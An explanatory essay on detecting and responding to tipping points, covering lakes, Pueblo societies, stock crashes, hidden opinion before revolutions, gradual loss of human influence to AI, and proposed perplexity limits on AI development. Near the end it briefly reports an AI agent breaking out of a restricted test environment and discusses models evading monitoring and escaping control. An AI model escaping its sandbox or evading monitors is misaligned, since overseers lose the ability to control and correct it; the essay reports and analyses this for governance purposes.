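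Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. Simulations suggested that uneven sampling, dating errors and the decay of older remains were unlikely to explain this. Chance is harder to rule out. If each indicator had an even chance of rising in each region, at least seven of the nine regions would show both rises about 9 per cent of the time if the indicators always moved together, and about 0.1 per cent of the time if they were independent. The true probability is probably between these figures, though neighbouring regions with the same weather are not fully separate cases.

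The lead times also varied widely. IFLScience reports that the population around Paris crashed about 6,225 years ago, and that warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the crash.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) had more precise data in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States built with timber, and the outermost ring of a beam shows the year the tree was cut. Counting the trees cut each year gives a record of building from about AD 500 to 1300. Four long periods of building each ended in a slump, when communities broke up and people changed how they made things. Scheffer and colleagues split the last period in two, which gave them five slumps to study.

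They think public opinion tipped. In their model, the average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content with the old ways, to +1, when everyone wants change:

A this year = tanh(P + c × A last year + random shocks)

P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and tanh keeps the attitude A between −1 and +1. If c is 1.5, raising P from 0 to 0.20 moves the resting attitude only from −0.86 to −0.65, but it raises the correlation between one year's attitude and the next from 0.39 to 0.87. When P rises to 0.21, the attitude jumps to +0.92.

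Because the Pueblo farmers can't be surveyed, Scheffer and colleagues used tree cutting as a proxy, assuming that unrest would affect how many trees people cut. They calculated autocorrelation and variance in a 60-year window, or a 20-year one for the two short periods, and both rose before four of the five slumps. After comparing each record with 1,000 randomised versions, they put the probability of getting these rises in autocorrelation by chance at 0.4 per cent. Bad harvests can't be the whole explanation, because growing conditions had sometimes been worse in the middle of a period without causing a slump.

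The exception was the most dramatic case, the late 1200s, when all the farmers left the Four Corners region. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that outside causes, including the climate, must account for the departure, though they allow that the record may be too short and noisy to show a signal. Good independent evidence points to a severe climatic downturn. Still, this reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, because a signal counts as evidence of internal decline and a missing signal counts as evidence of an outside shock.

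Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, did find a signal before the same exodus. They measured how much settlements differed in size, using surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings. At Mesa Verde, in the Four Corners region, the differences grew before the inhabitants left. But they also grew at Zuni, further south, where people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns within a generation, with no evidence of violence. Differences in the size of public buildings grew only at Mesa Verde. This measure might distinguish a disaster from a peaceful reorganisation, but two cases are too few to tell.

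In all three studies, the researchers knew beforehand that a collapse or transformation had happened. Scheffer and colleagues picked the start of each slump by eye and ended their analysis there. A Pueblo observer would have needed 60 years of counts to calculate the first value, and even then couldn't have told whether a rise in that value would end in a slump or fade away. The studies also didn't include comparable societies that survived, so they can't show how often the same signals appear without a collapse or transformation.

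### A century of share prices

Stock markets have long quiet periods, so researchers can count false alarms. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined 115 years of the Dow Jones index in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*. Variability rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. A lake would show the same pattern if storms grew stronger but it still recovered from them as quickly as before. Guttal and colleagues therefore think the market was not close to a tipping point and that growing shocks pushed it out of a stable state.

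They found sixteen periods of strongly rising variability. Nine of these alarms, or 56 per cent, came before a crisis, but that count is generous because three of the nine are doubtful. One came three years before the 1929 crash. Another began five years before the crash of 2000, and the index roughly doubled after that alarm. The third preceded a crisis in Israel in 1983, which American share prices would be unlikely to signal. Counting these three as false alarms lowers the share of true alarms to 38 per cent.

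Guttal and colleagues also tried a live forecast. Variability was rising in the American NASDAQ and German DAX indexes in September 2015, and they wrote that a crisis might be coming if the rise continued for a few months. Both indexes fell sharply in early 2016 but had regained most of the loss by the end of the year. The forecast's accuracy depends on how large a fall counts as a crisis, which nobody had specified.

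Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, examined the crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2008 and the Asian crisis of 1997. They used six series of prices and other market data, three indicators, and records of either 200 or 500 trading days. Autocorrelation rose convincingly before only one crash, Black Monday in October 1987, and that rise had a 4.5 per cent probability of arising by chance. The rise appeared in the 200-day record, but in the 500-day record autocorrelation fell before the same crash.

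Even the 1987 result is weak evidence. Diks and colleagues ran 36 tests, and about two should pass the usual 5 per cent standard by luck. Two passed, and the researchers showed that one of these results came from a quirk in how they had sorted the data. They also did not confirm the consistent rise in variability that Guttal and colleagues report, though they used different methods and crises. They point out that economists usually treat share prices as close to a random walk, in which shocks never fade and so there is no recovery to slow down.

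### When people believe the warning

Diks and colleagues suggest that the results are also poor because markets consist of "atoms that can think". If investors hear on Monday that a trusted forecaster expects a crash on Friday, they will try to sell on Thursday. Some will sell on Wednesday to get ahead of the others, and the crash may come on Monday afternoon, leaving no lead time because people believed the warning.

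A trusted warning can also prevent the crisis it predicts. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing computers that stored years as two digits. Few important systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented failures or the danger was always small.

A warning can prevent a crisis or cause one, which makes it hard to score a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster warns of ten banking crises that would all happen if nobody acted. Governments act in time to stop six, so only four of the warnings come true. A second forecaster names ten sound banks at random, and four of them fail because frightened customers withdraw their money. Both forecasters have a record of 40 per cent, although the first prevented six crises and the second caused four.

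Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warnings. Forecasters could seal their predictions and open them years later, which would make them easy to score but useless in the meantime. They could also publish a randomly chosen half and compare the results, but a central bank that expected a crisis could hardly decide at random whether to warn of it. The archaeological and historical share-price tests avoid the problem only because nobody at the time had the warnings. Their results may not hold once people start using the same signals.

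### Why revolutions surprise the revolutionaries

In politics, the information forecasters need may be hidden. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, starts from the fact that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. Pretending brings them safety and approval, but they have to be dishonest about their views.

A simple version of his model shows the result. Let x be how much a person privately wants change, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people who she thinks will openly oppose the government. Supporting the government brings her approval worth 1 − S and the comfort of honesty worth 1 − x. Opposing it brings her S and x. She joins the opposition if

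S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or more simply x > 1 − S

If everyone has an x of 0.8 and expects 10 per cent to protest, nobody protests, but if a minor event raises that expectation to 21 per cent, everyone does. A country where everyone has an x of 0.3 would look just as loyal beforehand, but the same event would have no effect. Granovetter's rioters also wait for others to join, but Kuran's citizens have to guess how many others secretly agree with them.

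People with the most at stake in a revolution often fail to foresee it. Speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before Russia had its great revolution, which began within weeks. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

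Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argues that people there hid their hostility and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In May 1989 the East German government announced that almost 99 per cent of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. On 9 October, thousands of people gathered in Leipzig, and according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* no group had organised them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

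West Germans could speak freely, yet few of them expected reunification soon. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports that 23 per cent expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future in 1989, compared with 43 per cent in 1953. But the 1989 figure was more than three times the 7 per cent of 1983, apparently because people had noticed the reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union.

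Some historians think the signs were there much earlier. *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* (Kopstein, 2010) argues that the everyday resistance of workers wore the state down over four decades. The historian Stephen Kotkin looks at the rulers instead and compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* calls this account "stridently revisionist", particularly because it treats the opposition as almost irrelevant outside Poland.

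These accounts may explain why East Germany was weak, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted when it would fall. Cuba and North Korea lost Soviet support soon afterwards and went through severe economic crises, but both governments survived. A forecaster who relied on economic trouble and discontented workers would have raised false alarms there. As *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (2009) points out, a prediction is a good test of a theory partly because nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the event.

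Kuran's evidence has a similar weakness, because he deliberately restricts himself to revolutions that nobody anticipated, so his cases can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise. Opp also concludes from surveys in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of success, whereas Kuran's argument implies that people underestimate how many others will join. But the protesters answered after they had won, and may have remembered more confidence than they had felt.

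Hidden opinions might still show up in behaviour that involves sacrifice or risk, such as emigrating or moving savings abroad. A secret ballot would measure them more directly, but it can also set off political change. In June 1989 Poland's government allowed a partly free election, and the opposition won all but one of the seats open to it. People then knew how many others agreed with them, and Poland had a non-communist prime minister by September.

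### Measuring a loss of influence to AI

A gradual loss of human influence to AI could also go unnoticed, because people might keep their formal authority long after they had stopped using it. Figures on the pace of AI research, such as METR's, measure how fast AI is improving but not how much people depend on it. Tracking that dependence would require measuring whether people still earn a large share of income, whether they make the important decisions themselves, and whether they could manage without AI.

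Statistical offices already publish labour's share of national income, but it is a poor warning sign because it can fall for many reasons. In the United States it dropped by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before AI could do much office work, and economists still disagree about why. It could also stay high if a few very well-paid people earned most of the wages. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment in 2025, proposed additional measures, including how much economic value goes to AI and whether people can still understand the laws that govern them.

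Some data on decisions come from AI companies. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, records whether users hand a task over to the company's model, Claude, or work on it with the model. In August 2025, handing over was slightly more common, at 49 per cent against 47. By November, working together was again more common, at 52 per cent against 45. The index covers only one company's users and doesn't weight tasks by importance, so a drafted email counts as much as a hospital's budget.

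*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, examined about 1.5 million conversations. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand, but the potential for harm grew over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction could mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

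Counting how often officials overrule an AI system has a similar flaw. The count could fall because the system makes fewer mistakes or because the officials have stopped checking. If regulators set a minimum, officials might overrule a few harmless recommendations each month to meet it. A better test would be to slip in some recommendations known to be wrong. If officials caught 45 out of 50 last year and 20 out of 50 this year, they would be losing control in practice even if they still signed every decision.

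Researchers can also directly test how well people work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

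A hospital or tax office could go further and switch off its AI for one day each year. If staff took two hours to restore normal service one year and two days the next, the institution would have become harder to run without AI. The test resembles the yeast experiment, in which researchers exposed cultures to salt and checked whether they recovered. It would measure the institution's resilience, but not the point at which the loss of influence becomes permanent.

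Nobody knows what level of any of these measures should trigger a warning. The lake researchers could compare their lake with an unfertilised one next door, and the beekeepers could compare their hives with treated ones. Researchers have no such comparison for AI, because it has spread to every modern society, and countries that adopt it slowly still trade and compete with those that adopt it quickly. They also have no example of a society that has lost its influence to AI, so they cannot calculate how many real losses an indicator would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

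Earlier waves of automation are the nearest substitute. Farming employed roughly 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. An indicator based on farm jobs would have raised an alarm for a century, even though most former farm workers and their children found other work and kept their votes. AI could have a different effect because, unlike tractors, it might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move into.

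## What can be done when a threshold cannot be located?

Nobody has a tested early-warning method for a loss of human influence to AI, and the methods for lakes and ocean currents are often wrong. Even a reliable warning is of little use if people cannot respond in time. The lead time they need depends on how long they take to decide, how fast they can change the driver, and how fast the system responds.

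*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) compares fast and slow remedies in a computer model of a lake fishery. The lake can flip from having many large predatory fish to having few, either because anglers catch too many of them or because building houses along the shore destroys the habitat there. A ban on fishing takes effect within a season, but a damaged shoreline recovers only over decades.

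In the model, the usual indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun, which Biggs and colleagues describe as often too late to prevent it. A rapid cut in angling could still prevent the shift at that stage, but shoreline restoration had to begin at least 45 years beforehand, according to Environmental Research Web (2009). Biggs concluded that the indicators may be useful only where people can change the driver quickly.

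Biggs and colleagues suggest looking for a critical level of the indicator instead of waiting for a trend. They also want governments to respond faster. One way to do both is to agree beforehand to close the fishery when the indicator reaches a set level, so that the lead time isn't lost to arguing about whether to close it.

Michael Pace and colleagues tested a rule like this on a real lake in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017). According to the University of Virginia, they gradually added nutrients to one lake, kept enriching a second, and left a third alone. When measurements in the first lake passed limits set in advance, they stopped adding nutrients. The algae soon declined to about the level in the untouched lake, while the second lake had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before that bloom.

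This is the best evidence that people can act on a warning signal in time, but it comes from one lake where the researchers were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop overnight. Lake Veluwe took seventeen years to clear after the authorities cut its phosphorus. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

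### Crossing a threshold and coming back

People who miss a warning may still have some time to act. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system can briefly pass its threshold without tipping, provided the driver returns across it before the system has moved far. The paper uses simple models of parts of the climate, with warming that peaks and then falls back to 1.5°C.

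The standard model of a tipping point shows how brief "briefly" is. If the driver goes past the threshold by at most R, follows a smooth arc, and spends a time t on the far side, the system recovers as long as

R × t² < 4/√3, or about 2.3

This approximation holds for small overshoots and ignores random shocks.

| Furthest the driver goes past the threshold | Longest safe time past it |
|---|---|
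| 0.0025 | 30 time units |
| 0.01 | 15 time units |
| 0.04 | 8 time units |

An overshoot four times as large has to end in half the time to avoid tipping the system. The time allowed also depends on how quickly the system responds, so Ritchie and colleagues expect more leeway for slow parts of the climate, such as the AMOC, than for fast ones. A few decades past the threshold might do the AMOC no lasting harm, but could be too long for a system that responds within a few years.

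Nobody can calculate this allowance without knowing where the threshold is and how fast the system responds, so it doesn't justify planning an overshoot. It is still a good reason to keep cutting emissions after a threshold may have been crossed. For example, someone who thinks the AMOC passed its threshold last year should want faster cuts.

### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

Reducing a driver often takes many countries or companies, and each would prefer the others to pay. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students played a game in groups of ten. Each had ten chips that cost €0.10 to contribute and ten that cost €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players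 could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when they were uncertain how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only the range.

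The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and each player gives 15 chips, anyone who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to hold back as long as they trust the others to give. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so an expensive chip costs the player €1 and returns 20 cents. Because the same chip returns €2 to the group, the group would do best to give all 200 chips, but each player does better by keeping the expensive ones.

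With these payoffs, giving an expensive chip pays off for the giver only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a similar dividing line. Groups with a narrow range often avoided the loss, while those with a wide range almost never did. Research that halves a very wide range may therefore not change behaviour at all. For the AMOC, Kopp and colleagues cite a review that put the threshold anywhere between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming.

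The logic probably applies to states and companies better than the success rates do. The students played for small sums, had equal resources, and knew a threshold existed. Governments disagree about whether there is one, and some would lose much more than others from crossing it. Unlike the students, they also deal with each other for decades and can punish cheating. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. This gave countries a reason to join even if they didn't know how much damage the ozone layer could take.

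A limit that people choose, such as a round number, needs enforcement to have the effect that a known natural threshold would have without it. The students could agree on any target, but missing it carried no automatic penalty, so the target did little to change what an extra chip was worth to the person who gave it.

### Do thresholds help people act?

Kopp and colleagues object to using tipping points to guide policy, even where the underlying science is sound. If scientists knew that warming of exactly 1.50°C would melt the ice sheets and kill the reefs, that might justify enormous efforts to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps including spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The real thresholds are too uncertain for any particular level of warming to justify such emergency measures.

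Governments chose 1.5°C as a political target, largely because of expected economic harm and the danger to vulnerable countries, yet many people treat it as that kind of threshold. Surveys in 2017 found that participants in climate negotiations often confused such targets with tipping points. Kopp told Grist that passing 1.5°C without dramatic consequences could damage scientists' credibility when people most need to listen to them.

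Kopp and his colleagues also doubt that tipping points prompt action. Governments tend to change policy after an event that everybody sees as a crisis, as New York did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An ice sheet passes its threshold without any such event, and nobody will be able to say on which day it happened. Kopp and his colleagues would rather talk about "potential surprises" and plan for them because the damage could be large, whether or not they meet a definition of a tipping point.

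Timothy Lenton, who has led much of the research on climate tipping points, replied in Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that the critique could give readers the false impression that they don't exist. He also said that it misrepresents his and his colleagues' efforts to define the term. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risk.

Neither side has much evidence about how people respond. Lenton relies on personal experience, and Kopp and colleagues present their claims about fear and fatalism as hypotheses to test. They cite one experiment in which some people were told about gradual climate change and others about tipping points. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was, which gives little support to the view that the term inspires people or the view that it paralyses them.

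Kopp and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to ask what somebody would do only if they knew that a tipping point was close. A coastal city, for example, can plan higher sea walls for a rapid loss of ice. For most other proposed climate tipping points, the answer is to cut emissions faster, which people already have reason to do. This doesn't make the tipping points less real, and Lenton is right that a chance of abrupt loss is a reason to cut emissions sooner and further than the gradual damage alone would justify.

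Waiting for a threshold before acting can also excuse harm below it. Suppose that damage to a river rises in proportion to pollution, and the law sets a limit of 50 units because officials believe the river will tip there. A factory that releases 10 units can legally increase this to 49 and do nearly five times as much damage. Helmut Hillebrand, who led the analysis of 4,601 field results, says in Springer Nature Communities' *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change* that many policy documents assumed thresholds exist when there was little general evidence beyond case studies. A limit is safer if it comes with a charge on every unit below it, which gives the factory a reason to stay at 10.

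### Capability limits for AI

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers have set thresholds of their own by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for such a capability, researchers can ask novices to attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

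The capability thresholds that AI companies set are decision rules rather than tipping points. The danger may grow smoothly with a model's ability, and the company picks a point at which it has to act. Because it tests models only periodically, that point has to come some way before the danger. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for a new round of tests whenever effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that barely passed one round would then have, by the next, at most two-thirds of the effective computing power at which it was expected to become dangerous.

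The buffer works only if ability grows fairly predictably with effective computing power and the company has correctly judged which level is dangerous. The company also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did for AI research in November 2026. A company that stops while its rivals continue is like the student who gives up an expensive chip.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits to address this. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

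Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The scores OpenAI published fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an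 AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, and that the pause made the company lose ground to its competitors.

The proposal has a clear advantage when nobody can locate the threshold, because it asks developers to show that they can still see what their models are doing, which is easier to check than how close those models are to escaping control. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. That leaves the proposal non-binding, like the pledges made by Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

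Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later stage of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on AECI, the index METR used to measure Anthropic's pace:

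| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the other two drawbacks Kaplan raised. Companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks in this type of training contributed to some recent incidents.

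He would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because people without that access can't test models used only internally.

It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity alone would slow AI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, particularly once companies had no other way to improve their models.

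Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share several of Kaplan's concerns but would still welcome the limit. In their extreme example of cheating, a model that never produces the letter Z could be very capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. They expect auditors to catch cheating this crude and the rules to improve over time.

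Larsen and colleagues worry more about improvements in algorithms that companies discover but cannot use under a cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year during a two-year cap, a company could make a ninefold jump almost at once when it dropped the cap. That might overwhelm institutions that could have adapted to the same change spread over two years, much as a system can tip because its driver changes too fast. The researchers suggest restricting research on algorithms too, and note that lifting a limit gradually would avoid some of the problem.

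Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only measure are strong, but Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" as well. The main unsettled question is who enforces the limit. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Biggs and colleagues' fishery shows why it makes sense to build such tools before anyone knows whether they will be needed. If an inspection system takes three years to design, one year's warning is too short unless the work began at least two years before the warning.

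### What each remedy requires people to know

The available remedies differ in how much knowledge they demand, and in whether they are still useful if the harm turns out to be gradual:

| Remedy | What people need to know | Under gradual harm | Under abrupt harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a margin | Roughly where danger might begin | Helps, because a lower driver does less damage | Helps if the margin is large enough |
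| Slow the change | What the driver is | Delays harm and gives time to adapt | Helps, especially if speed itself causes tipping |
| Spare capacity | Which functions people can't do without | Helps people cope | Helps absorb shocks |
| Barriers between systems | How failures spread | Helps little, unless damage passes between systems | Helps contain a cascade |
| Means of reversal | How to restore what was lost | Helps | Helps, unless no return is possible |
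| Better monitoring | What to measure, and which level should raise an alarm | Helps, since the trend itself is informative | Helps only if the warning leaves enough lead time |

The safety margin needed before a threshold depends on the speed of approach, just as a car's braking distance depends on its speed. CO₂ has been rising by about 2.6 ppm a year. If governments took ten years to act on a warning, and the yearly rise then fell steadily to zero over thirty years, CO₂ would rise by 26 ppm during the delay and 39 ppm during the slowdown, or 65 ppm in all. If CO₂ had been rising half as fast, and governments had cut the yearly rise by the same amount each year after the same delay, the total would be about 23 ppm, so halving the speed cuts the necessary margin by almost two-thirds, wherever the threshold is.

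Spare capacity and barriers don't require anyone to locate a threshold either. If each failure causes 1.2 more on average, a cascade can grow without limit. Barriers that stop a quarter of those further failures reduce the average to 0.9, and the expected total falls to ten failures. If the true average is 1.5, the same barriers leave it above one, so the cascade can still grow without limit, though more slowly. Barriers can also block help, so the best ones can be removed afterwards. The Spanish grid had to disconnect from France's to contain the blackout, then reconnect to restart.

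Ways to reverse a loss are useful under the widest range of assumptions. A hospital that can work without AI is better off whether its AI system fails in a day or gets worse over ten years. But these ways have to exist before the loss. The Portuguese power stations could restart without outside electricity because engineers had prepared them for it, and a government that dismisses everyone who knows how to do a job without AI may have nobody left to train their replacements. Extinction cannot be reversed, so people have to rely on the other remedies for that danger.

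Monitoring depends most on knowing the system well enough to choose what to measure, what level should trigger an alarm, and which remedy would work in time. It is most valuable when people can apply the remedy quickly, as with the nutrients in Pace's lake. Where the only remedy takes 45 years, spending money to start it now will probably do more good than spending it on a better alarm.
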